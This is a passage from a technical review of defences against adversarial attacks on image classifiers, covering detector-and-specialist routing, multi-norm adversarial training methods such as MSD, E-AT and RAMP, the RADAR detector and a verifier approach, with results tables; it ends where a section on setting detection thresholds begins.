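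The detector trained at ε = 0.001 makes a good worked example. When Rando and colleagues paired it with the specialist trained at ε = 0.03, clean accuracy fell to 51.81%. The appendix gives the original head 97.53% on clean images, slightly more than in the main results, and the specialist 0.61%. So

51.81 = (1 − r) · 97.53 + r · 0.61

r = (97.53 − 51.81) / (97.53 − 0.61) ≈ 0.47

The detector sends about 47% of clean images to the wrong head (r ≈ 0.47), which misclassifies nearly all of them. The rate is the same when the detector is paired with the specialist trained at ε = 0.1, because the detector receives the same images in both cases. A high false-alarm rate is expected, since this detector was trained on changes so small that it barely distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. Its detection accuracy on PGD images at ε = 0.001 is 58.2%, where chance is 50%.

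Sending clean images to a specialist by mistake does little harm if the specialist classifies them well. The same detector paired with the specialist trained at ε = 0.001 has a clean accuracy of 96.9%, because that specialist handles clean images almost as well as the original head. This supports including some clean images in a specialist's training set. However, the pairing is useless as a defence, classifying only 1.1% of PGD images correctly at ε = 0.03.

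Finding r for attacked images takes one more step. The appendix gives each detector's accuracy D on a test set that contains both clean and attacked images. Several scores are almost exactly 50%, which suggests that half the images are attacked. In that case

D = [(1 − r_clean) + r_attacked] / 2

r_attacked = 2D − 1 + r_clean

The system trained at ε = 0.1 can be used to check both formulas. Its detector sends about 0.1% of clean images to the specialist and has D = 81.4% for PGD at ε = 0.03, so it catches 2 × 0.814 − 1 + 0.001, or 62.9%, of those attacks. The specialist classifies 99.5% of these attacked images correctly, and the original head classifies none correctly. The predicted accuracy is 62.6%, which matches what Rando and colleagues measured. Nearly all of the loss comes from the detector, which was trained on larger changes and misses more than a third of these smaller ones.

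Applied to the system trained at ε = 0.03, the same method gives the following estimates.

| Input | Share sent to the specialist | Specialist's accuracy | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6% | 0.6% | 96.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 1% | 2% | 88.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 99.8% | 84% | 84.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 100% | 71% | 70.7% |
| C&W | 14% | 41% | 5.7% |

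Under FGSM attacks, the detector works almost perfectly, and the errors come from the specialist. The detector misses nearly every PGD attack at ε = 0.001, but this reduces accuracy only slightly because the original head still classifies most of those images correctly.

### Why the C&W attack got through

Both the detector and the specialist fail under the C&W attack. The detector catches only about 14% of the attacked images, and the original head, which receives the rest, classifies 0.1% of them correctly. The specialist correctly classifies about 41% of the attacked images that reach it. A second estimate, from pairing it with the detector trained at ε = 0.001, is about 32%.

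The detector limits the system more than the specialist does. The system would score only about 14% with a perfect specialist, but between 32% and 41% with a perfect detector and the existing specialist. Replacing the specialist with the single head trained on mixed data would bring the score only to about 12%. The pairings that Rando and colleagues measured also suggest that the detector is the greater limit.

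| Detector trained at | Specialist trained at | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.03 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.03 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 5.7% |
| ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.001 | 97.6% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.03 | 51.8% | 94.9% | 29.4% |
| ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.001 | 96.9% | 1.1% | 71.0% |

Changing only the specialist adds 4 points under C&W, and changing only the detector adds 24. Changing both adds 65 but leaves the system with almost no protection against PGD at ε = 0.03. No pairing of detector and specialist does well in all three columns.

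The parts trained at ε = 0.001 probably handle C&W better because C&W makes small changes. PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget, but in the setting that Carlini and Wagner used, C&W's objective doesn't reward raising the wrong class's score further once it is the highest. C&W images therefore tend to lie just across the decision boundary, and a detector that learned to recognise large displacements can easily miss such small ones.

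A better-tuned C&W attack might be even harder to detect. The attack's constant c sets how much weight it gives to fooling the network relative to keeping the change to the image small. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works on each image, but Rando and colleagues fixed c at 50, which usually produces a larger change than necessary.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on PGD still detected C&W and AutoAttack images well.

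The attacks from the larger transformer expose a different weakness, which seems to lie in the specialist. Missed attacks are probably not the main problem, because replacing the detector with the one trained at ε = 0.001, which flags lightly altered images much more readily, raises accuracy only from 43.3% to 44.1%. A weakness in the specialist would make sense if it relies on how the features are displaced, since an attack computed on another network may displace them in other directions.

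### A small task and an uninformed attacker

Sorting images into nine broad classes is easy, because a network can mistake one dog breed for another, which would be an error on the full ImageNet list, and still be counted as correct. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, ran a comparable test with all 1,000 classes on DINOv2, DINO's successor. Without a defence, the frozen networks with linear heads scored between 0.0% and 0.9% under PGD at ε = 8/255. The researchers then added ten learned vectors, or tokens, to the transformer's input. They trained these tokens on attacks against the original network, so that the features of an attacked image would stay close to those of its clean version.

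Accuracy under attack rose to between 30.5% and 69.9%, depending on the network, while accuracy on clean images fell by an average of half a point. The scores under attack are far below 99.5%, even though the attacks did not take the tokens into account. Besides the difference in the number of classes, the tokens were trained on only 1,600 images, and without a router they had to handle both clean and attacked images.

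The choice of DINO probably matters less. Rando and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between DINO's features and those of networks trained with labels. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared seven label-free methods with training on labels in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), and found the label-free networks generally more robust on ImageNet. But DINO was not among the better ones. Its convolutional version averaged 34.2% under attack, against 34.5% for the network trained with labels and 40.5% for MoCoV3, the best label-free method.

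A more serious limit is that every attack in the experiment targeted an undefended model, and Rando and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Position* that robustness to small bounded changes is still largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences lack rigour.

A separate experiment in the 2022 paper gives a hint of what a better-informed attacker could do. Rando and colleagues adversarially trained a head on the same frozen transformer, using PGD attacks on the head being trained. They used three hidden layers because a linear head did not generalise well enough. Training worked for small attack budgets but collapsed for larger ones. At ε = 0.03, the attack moved the images' features into a region where the head could no longer separate the classes. At the same budget, a single linear layer had separated the classes with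 99.86% accuracy when the attacks were computed once against the original head.

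## Do specialists overfit to the attack they were trained on?

The specialist in Rando and colleagues' system classified almost every PGD image correctly but failed on most C&W images. Most networks trained on a single attack lose some accuracy on others, and how much they lose depends on how the new attack differs. It may have a different strength, use a different method under the same norm, use a different norm, or change the image in another way, such as by adding fog or rotating it.

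Two other training problems have similar names, but avoiding them does not ensure that a network will withstand an unfamiliar attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the accuracy of a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly collapses under PGD but stays high under the one-step attack, as He and colleagues observed. Robust overfitting occurs late in adversarial training, when accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Stopping training earlier usually limits this drop.

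### How specialists do on other attacks

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, trained specialists for several kinds of change to CIFAR-10 images. They trained the Euclidean and maximum-norm specialists adversarially, and the fog and snow specialists on images with artificial weather and no attacker. The table gives the accuracy of each network on its own, with attack budgets of 1.0 in the Euclidean norm and 8/255 in the maximum norm. The DeepFool attack steps toward the nearest decision boundary, and the RayS attack uses only the labels the network returns.

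| Test images | Undefended | Euclidean specialist | Maximum-norm specialist | Fog specialist | Snow specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.25% | 80.73% | 81.28% | 87.57% | 80.84% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 0.00% | 47.97% | 35.57% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 0.00% | 39.29% | 48.01% | 0.17% | 0.28% |
| DeepFool, Euclidean | 1.20% | 56.40% | 46.00% | 8.21% | 2.90% |
| DeepFool, maximum norm | 1.56% | 53.40% | 54.80% | 7.00% | 3.80% |
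| RayS, Euclidean | 1.43% | 54.40% | 53.80% | 2.00% | 6.00% |
| RayS, maximum norm | 0.71% | 40.00% | 46.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fog | 40.34% | 20.88% | 16.83% | 88.44% | 61.51% |
| Snow | 32.07% | 30.55% | 34.44% | 48.56% | 82.69% |

Under PGD, the Euclidean specialist scores 9 points lower on maximum-norm attacks than on Euclidean ones, and the maximum-norm specialist scores 12 points lower on Euclidean attacks than on maximum-norm ones. The fog and snow specialists score below 1% on both. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on foggy images. The maximum-norm specialist classifies 16.83% of them correctly, compared with 40.34% for the undefended network.

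If routed images follow the same pattern, a router that confuses the two norms will lose some accuracy, but one that sends a PGD image to the fog specialist will lose nearly all of it. The table may overstate this loss for static attacks, since PGD and DeepFool use the gradients of the network under test. But the two adversarially trained specialists were trained on attacks against themselves, and a specialist trained only on stored samples would probably handle fewer kinds of attack.

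Specialists usually lose little accuracy when the attack method changes but the norm stays the same. The maximum-norm specialist scores 48.01% under PGD, 54.80% under DeepFool and 46.50% under RayS. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) likewise finds that adversarial training carries over well between attacks under the same norm but poorly to norms not used in training. The tokens that Pulfer and colleagues trained on PGD also kept most of their effect under AutoAttack, with accuracies between 24.2% and 60.1%, though these attacks were again computed without taking the tokens into account.

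A specialist can overfit if its training attack is weak. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on l1 PGD attacks. It resisted that attack reasonably well, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added other attacks with the same l1 budget, including some that use no gradients. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) lists an l1-trained network that scores 59.5% under AutoAttack at the same budget of 12, so the l1 norm itself does not explain the low accuracy.

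**Strength.** Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined an MNIST network trained against maximum-norm attacks with ε = 0.3. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are exactly 0. The network had in effect overfitted to this limit, because its first layer had learned filters that output zero until a pixel's value exceeds 0.3. These filters block any change of up to 0.3 to a background pixel, but a slightly larger change gets through.

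The same filters explain why the network fails under other norms. An l1 attacker with a budget of 10 can switch ten pixels fully from 0 to 1, far past the threshold. The network scored 91.1% under maximum-norm attacks, 12.1% under l1 attacks and 11.3% under Euclidean ones. Tramèr and Boneh found these failures with attacks that use only the network's decisions. PGD alone would have missed most of this weakness, because the filters have zero gradient below the threshold and so provide no information about which pixels to change.

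Specialists can overfit to the norm used in their training attack. The gap between the Euclidean and maximum norms in the table from Xu and colleagues is a mild case. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and Singh list a network trained on maximum-norm attacks that scores 48.1% against those attacks but 6.3% against l1 attacks. The l1-trained network scores 59.5% against l1 attacks and 22.1% against maximum-norm attacks. A maximum-norm attacker alters every pixel a little, while an l1 attacker does best by altering a few pixels a lot.

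A network trained on one kind of image change can fail on another. Tramèr and Boneh also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained on maximum-norm attacks had 71.0% accuracy under such attacks but 8.9% under rotations and shifts. One trained on rotations and shifts had 82.5% accuracy under them but 0.0% under maximum-norm attacks.

### Why resistance to one change can rule out resistance to another

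Tramèr and Boneh proved that some of these trade-offs must exist in a simple statistical model. They start from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The example here again uses 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03.

A maximum-norm attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature between +1 and −1, but reversing all 10,000 weak features would take a budget of 10,000 × 0.06 = 600. Resisting either attacker alone is easy, because a classifier can rely on the strong feature against the maximum-norm attacker and on the sum of the weak features against the l1 attacker.

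No classifier can do well against both. The proof, in the full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, has four steps:

1. Take an input from class +1 and let the maximum-norm attacker reverse its weak features. The strong feature now looks like class +1 and the weak features like class −1.
2. Take an input from class −1 and let the l1 attacker flip its strong feature. The result again has a strong feature like class +1 and weak features like class −1.
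3. These attacked inputs have the same distribution, so any classifier labels them +1 with the same probability, a. That label is right for the input from class +1 and wrong for the input from class −1.
4. Swapping the classes gives inputs whose strong feature looks like class −1 and whose weak features look like class +1. Let b be the probability that the classifier labels these +1.

With the two classes equally common,

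accuracy under the maximum-norm attack = ½ (1 + a − b)

accuracy under the l1 attack = ½ (1 + b − a)

The two accuracies add up to 100%, so their average is 50%, the same as for a classifier that always answers +1. Stronger attacks within the same budgets could only lower this average. Like the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, this bound applies to a router with one specialist per norm.

A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh add some noise to the strong feature, place the features on a grid, and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. Suppose N = 49, which corresponds to shifts of up to 3 pixels, and there are at least 200 weak features. Then one classifier has an error below 10% under maximum-norm attacks and a different one does under shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of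 at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

Real images are much more complicated than this model, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They found a smaller trade-off in their experiments. They generated attacks of every kind for each training image and trained either on all of them ("avg") or only on the one with the highest loss ("max"). The table gives results for "max". The ceiling is the union accuracy that one network could reach if it matched each single-attack network on the attack that network was trained on.

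| Data and attacks | Ceiling | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum norm, Euclidean and l1 | 71.8% | 52.4% | not tested |
| MNIST, maximum norm and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm and l1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

On CIFAR-10 the loss is about 5 points, far less than the theorem would suggest. The large gap on MNIST comes partly from the threshold filters, which hid the l1 and Euclidean weaknesses from the gradient-based attacks used in training.

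The last column is for attacks that combine two kinds of change, for example half the rotation and half the pixel noise. These are difficult for a system with one specialist per attack family, because they don't fit into any single family.

Tramèr and Boneh also describe a simple router. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so the router could send images with such pixels to the rotation specialist and all others to the maximum-norm specialist. It would average about 76.8% accuracy over the two kinds of attack, compared with 73.0% for the best single network they trained. That network had not learned this rule, which they suggest may indicate a limit of adversarial training.

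### Training one network on several families

The main alternative to a set of specialists is one network trained on every attack family. The "avg" and "max" strategies train such a network, but with three norms they need about three times the compute of ordinary adversarial training. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) avoids the extra compute by picking one norm at random for each batch. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the attack.

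Multi steepest descent (MSD), from Maini and colleagues, merges the three attacks into one. At every step of PGD, it tries one step suited to each norm, projects each result back into that norm's budget, and keeps the result with the highest loss. The path to the final image can therefore switch between norms. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, training with MSD gave a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". The budgets were 0.03 in the maximum norm, 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 12 in the l1 norm.

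Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, train without Euclidean attacks. Their extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) uses either an l1 or a maximum-norm attack for each batch, favouring the one that currently does more damage. The justification is that a linear classifier that resists all changes within the l1 and maximum-norm budgets also resists every weighted average of those changes. At the usual budgets of 12 and 8/255, their formula implies that these averages include every change with a Euclidean length up to about 0.61, which covers the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. Without the averages, the guaranteed length is only about 0.22. Neural networks are not linear, but Croce and Hein conjecture that the argument holds approximately for them.

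E-AT is also faster than MSD and "max", with similar union accuracy. Three epochs of fine-tuning with E-AT raised the union accuracy of a maximum-norm network from 7.7% to 42.2%, at 160 seconds per epoch. MSD reached 42.6% at 306 seconds per epoch, and "max" reached 42.2% at 466 seconds per epoch.

RAMP, from Jiang and Singh, makes two changes to training. The first starts by identifying the two norms that are hardest to resist, which at the usual budgets are the maximum norm and l1. RAMP attacks each image in both norms and trains on the version with the higher loss. To discourage the network from losing its existing robustness, it adds a penalty when the output probabilities differ between the two attacked versions, counting only images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack it already resists. The second change protects clean accuracy. In every epoch, RAMP also computes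 an update from ordinary training on clean images, and in each layer it mixes in part of that update if it points in a similar direction to the adversarial one.

The table gives Jiang and Singh's comparison on CIFAR-10. All the networks are small ResNets trained from scratch, the attack is AutoAttack at the usual budgets, and the figures for the older multi-norm methods come from Croce and Hein.

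| Training | Clean | Maximum norm | Euclidean | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Euclidean only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| "Max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
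| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

Networks trained on several norms have at least about twice the union accuracy of single-norm networks, but the choice of multi-norm method matters much less. RAMP's lead over "max" is 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. MSD's large lead over "max" has disappeared, which suggests that tuning explained much of it. Maini and colleagues themselves found "max" hard to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 40% union accuracy in only 10% of the settings they tried, whereas MSD exceeded 50% in around 40% of them.

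The differences are larger when the budgets or the networks change. With a Euclidean budget of 1.5, which E-AT's geometric argument does not cover, union accuracy is 25.5% for E-AT and 37.1% for RAMP. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a transformer for one epoch gives 23.4% with E-AT and 29.1% with RAMP.

This table also shows the most that specialists could gain. If a router always recognised the norm and sent each image to the matching single-norm network, and the attacker targeted that network, union accuracy could not exceed 48.1%, the maximum-norm network's score on its own attack. RAMP already reaches 44.6% without a router, so perfect routing would add at most 3.5 points at these budgets.

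*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to RAMP's framework, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two less common sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) goes back to using several experts with a router. Its union accuracy is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

*Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of the accuracies under maximum-norm and Euclidean attacks, which is always at least as high as the true union accuracy. Comparing such figures therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

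### More variety in training

A developer can apply the same idea to a specialist by training it on more kinds of attack. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, did this with 21 attacks, including the three norms, fog, snow, blur and elastic distortion. They first fine-tuned a maximum-norm CIFAR-10 network on individual attacks, for three epochs each, and measured how this changed its accuracy against the others. Summed over all pairs of attacks, accuracy fell. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most of the other attacks, but training on most of those others weakened resistance to norm-bounded attacks.

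Calibrated Adversarial Sampling picks one attack per training step. It favours attacks for which recent training lowered the loss on both that attack and the others, but occasionally picks rarely used ones. On CIFAR-10 it raised average robust accuracy from 33.51% to 51.79%. Picking attacks at random reached 51.41%, so nearly all of the gain came from the variety of attacks rather than the selection rule. PCGrad, which computes all 21 attacks at every step and reconciles their gradients, reached 52.07% but took about 20 times as long. These figures are weighted averages, and union accuracy over the 21 attacks would be lower.

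Adding attacks one after another is riskier, because fine-tuning on a new attack reduces resistance to old ones. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) started with a CIFAR-10 network that scored 69.7% under Euclidean attacks and 2.08% under StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv alone raised the StAdv score to 54.5% but cut the Euclidean score to 45.45%. Fine-tuning next on maximum-norm attacks cut the StAdv score to 11.17%. This supports using separate specialists, since a developer who copies a network before fine-tuning it still has the old one, although the router then has to choose between them for each input.

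Dai and colleagues reduce the forgetting with an extra penalty. They prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is bounded by how far each attack can move the network's logits, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Their penalty therefore grows with the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version. With the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv lowered the Euclidean score only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Even before the network was trained on StAdv, the penalty raised accuracy under that attack from 2.08% to 48.23%. However, it lowered clean accuracy from 91.17% to 89.43% and doubled the initial training time. A similar penalty could help specialists, but Dai and colleagues tested it only on networks that train against attacks on themselves.

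Varying the strength of the training attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues did, is simpler and should make a network less likely to learn a threshold tied to one strength. Xu and colleagues instead trained separate specialists at two strengths per norm, such as 6/255 and 8/255, which gives the router more networks to choose from. Neither approach helps much against a new norm, because a maximum-norm attack with ε below 8/255 never produces an image in which a few pixels change completely.

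### Testing on attacks left out of training

A developer can estimate how narrow a specialist is by testing it on attacks left out of its training. The estimate depends on which attacks are left out. Training on PGD and testing on AutoAttack under the same norm, for example, checks only for overfitting to the attack method, which is usually the mildest form of overfitting.

How much a spam filter overfits can depend on the attack used to test it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) retrained a text-message filter built on the language model BERT with only some attacks, including one that inserts characters into words, and compared it with a filter trained on all of them. On five unseen attacks of the same class as character insertion, the first filter scored at most 2.3 points lower than the second, but it scored 19.8 points lower on homoglyphs, which replace letters with lookalikes from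 other alphabets.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built an image benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from attacks that defences do not usually train on. They found that the defences of the time gave little protection against these attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) similarly trains networks on one maximum-norm attack and tests them on 23 types of perturbation, 12 of which come from running AutoAttack's four attacks in three norms.

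Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on only one attack, then tested them on 12, eight of them from ImageNet-UA. The table gives some of the results. Uniform noise is a version of their penalty that takes less compute and uses random changes to the image instead of attacks.

| Training | Clean | Own attack | StAdv | Snow | Pixel | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
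| Euclidean | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 24.59% | 14.99% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| Euclidean, logit penalty | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 28.71% | 22.50% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| Maximum norm | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 36.79% | 20.57% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| Maximum norm, uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 33.40% | 26.57% | 51.63% | 8.36% |

An attacker who could choose among the 12 attacks for each image would defeat the networks without a penalty almost every time, even though the averages look respectable. The penalties raise union accuracy, but it stays below 9%. Uniform noise also lowers the maximum-norm network's accuracy by 10 points on the attack it trained on.

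Training on several norms also gives some protection against other image changes. Jiang and Singh tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on six unseen attacks: fog, snow, elastic distortion, Gabor noise, a JPEG-based attack, and one that changes a limited number of pixels. Union accuracy was 26.1% for RAMP, 24.4% for "max", 21.9% for E-AT and 19.1% for the best single-norm network. On common image corruptions such as blur, which involve no attacker, the l1-only network scored higher than RAMP, at 78.2% against 75.5%.

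## How does a router recognise an attack and choose a network?

Specialists help only if a router sends them the right inputs. With hard routing, the other networks cannot correct a wrong choice. Researchers have tried four rules for choosing a network.

| Rule | What the router reads | What it trains on | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with a threshold | The image, or features from the original model | Clean and attacked images, marked as such | Misses unfamiliar attacks and flags some clean images |
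| Disagreement | Outputs of an ordinary and a robust network | Nothing, or the two networks' outputs on clean and attacked images | Misses attacks that fool both networks and flags clean images that only one gets right |
| Attack-type classifier | The image or its features | Attacked images, each marked with its type | Confuses similar types and forces new attacks into old ones |
| Most confident network | Each network's confidence | Nothing, or labelled images for a separate confidence estimate | Picks a network that is confidently wrong |

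### A detector with a threshold

A detector gives each image a score that should be higher for attacked images, and the router sends every image above a threshold to the specialist. The hit rate is the share of attacked images above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that attacked images nearly always score lower than clean ones, which can happen when the attacker optimises against the score.

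Some detectors read the original model's internal features. Replacing that model can change both the number of features and their distribution (*GraphRectify*, 2026), so a developer who updates the model may need a new router too. The original model also affects how easy detection is. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its detectors balance hits and false alarms better when the underlying classifier has had robust training, which moves clean images further from the decision boundary. A second-layer design loses that benefit if it keeps an ordinary network for clean images.

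### RADAR: adversarial training for the detector

A detector trained on static attacks has never met an attacker who tries to fool it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, therefore train the detector adversarially and leave the classifier unchanged. Their detector is a complete network, such as a ResNet-50 with two outputs, "clean" and "attacked". It reads the image directly. Their method, RADAR, has two stages:

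1. Train the detector for 20 epochs on clean images and on PGD images that fool the classifier.
2. Train it for another 20 epochs on attacks that try to fool both the classifier and the current detector.

The attacker's two aims can conflict, because a larger change fools the classifier more reliably but is easier to detect. Lapid and colleagues use two attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues (2021) that deal with this conflict. Selective PGD works at each step only on a network that it has not yet fooled. Orthogonal PGD also removes the part of the step that would affect the other network. If g is the gradient for the network under attack and h the gradient for the other, the step follows

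g − [(g · h) / (h · h)] h

This direction is at right angles to h, so a small step along it barely changes the other network's loss. RADAR is trained on orthogonal PGD and tested on both attacks.

The table gives averages over six detectors at ε = 16/255, twice the common budget. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. An attack succeeds if it fools both networks when the threshold is set to flag 5% of clean images.

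| Data and attack | AUC before RADAR | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, orthogonal PGD | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, selective PGD | 0.12 | 0.98 | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN, orthogonal PGD | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN, selective PGD | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Before the second stage, the same detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary PGD images, so a perfect score on static attacks did not predict performance on adaptive ones. After it, their average AUC on ordinary PGD images was still at least 0.99. Lapid and colleagues also compared RADAR with four earlier detectors. At ε = 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, RADAR's robust accuracy under orthogonal PGD was 99.8%. ContraNet, which regenerates each image and compares the result with the original, reached 89.8%, and the other three scored 0.0%.

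The near-perfect figures may overstate RADAR's robustness. Any change allowed under a small budget ε is also allowed under a larger one, so the best possible attack cannot become less successful as ε grows. Yet attacks on RADAR generally succeeded more often at smaller budgets, with success rates of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. So orthogonal PGD must have missed attacks that exist at larger budgets. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss stops improving after a few steps, which they interpret as robustness, but misleading gradients, like those of networks trained on one-step attacks, could produce the same pattern.

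RADAR also requires a lot of computation. Its detector can be as large as the classifier, whereas Rando and colleagues needed only one extra linear layer. According to the journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), adversarial training takes substantially more computation for a detector than for a classifier, and the researchers used only 50 ImageNet classes to keep the training feasible. However, a detector that takes the image itself as input can work with different classifiers. Detectors trained alongside one network had an AUC of at least 0.94 on CIFAR-10 attacks against the others.

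RADAR detects attacks but doesn't send the attacked images to another network. When the detector flags an image, the system disregards the classifier's label, and the accuracy figures in the journal version leave out those labels. One CIFAR-10 classifier has the same accuracy, 92.40%, on clean images and on the test sets with attacks, because the detector removes the attacked images. This result doesn't show whether a specialist could have labelled them correctly.

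The difference between rejecting and routing can be large. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds a detector to adversarially trained classifiers and tests the pair with an adaptive attack. In one test the classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 55.88%, and the detector's hit rate was 73.03%. If the two were independent, the share of attacked images that were either correctly classified or flagged would be

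55.88% + 44.12% × 0.7303 = 88.10%

The measured figure was 83.08%. The detector therefore caught only about 62% of the images that fooled the classifier. If the hit rate covers all attacked images, the detector also flagged 82% of the images that the classifier labelled correctly. Rejecting these images does not count as an error in this measure, but a router would replace their correct labels with the specialist's answers. The specialist would need to classify at least 63% of the flagged images correctly to match the classifier on its own.

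### A verifier that could double as a specialist

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a later detector that is closer to the specialist design. The method freezes a classifier and trains a copy of it, called the verifier. For each training image, an attack searches for a change that makes the classifier predict a chosen wrong class and also stops the verifier from predicting the true class. The verifier then learns to give the attacked image its true label. Another loss term keeps the verifier's outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

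If the classifier assigns image x to class c, the score is

A(x) = 1 − p_verifier(c | x)

If a classifier labels an attacked image of a pelican "kite" and the verifier gives "kite" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 95% of clean images assigned to that class score below it. With a single threshold for all classes, a class that is difficult for the verifier would produce most of the false alarms.

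Vashagh and Razavi-Far reject flagged images. A router could instead return the verifier's answer, because the verifier has learned to recover true labels. One network would then serve as both detector and specialist.

The table gives hit rates at two false-alarm rates. The attacks target the classifier and the verifier together, and the figures cover only images that fool the classifier. STL-10 is another ten-class image collection.

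| Data | PGD, 1% false alarms | PGD, 5% false alarms | C&W, 1% false alarms | C&W, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 24.8% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% |

These rates are much lower than RADAR's, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use targeted attacks and a smaller budget, and they don't test RADAR. Their results look more consistent than RADAR's. On CIFAR-10, two maximum-norm attacks left out of training gave hit rates of 38.6% and 39.0%, almost the same as PGD's.

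Most of the benefit comes from training on attacks that target both networks. Without this training, the CIFAR-10 verifier's AUC under PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.01. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also added a term that makes an attacked image's internal activations resemble those of clean images from the target class. Leaving this term out raised the detection AUC from 0.79 to 0.83 but lowered the verifier's clean accuracy.

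The C&W results probably depend on image size. The attack's Euclidean budget was 3.0 on every data set. The largest changes used in training had a maximum norm of 8/255, which for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images is a Euclidean length of at most 1.7, so the C&W attacker could make much larger changes than any the verifier was trained on. STL-10 images have 96 × 96 pixels. If the networks processed them at full size, the training changes could have a Euclidean length of up to 5.2, which is well above the C&W budget.

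### Setting the threshold when attacks are rare

Detection tests often use equal numbers of clean and attacked images. A real service may receive one attack or fewer per thousand images, in which case false alarms matter much more.

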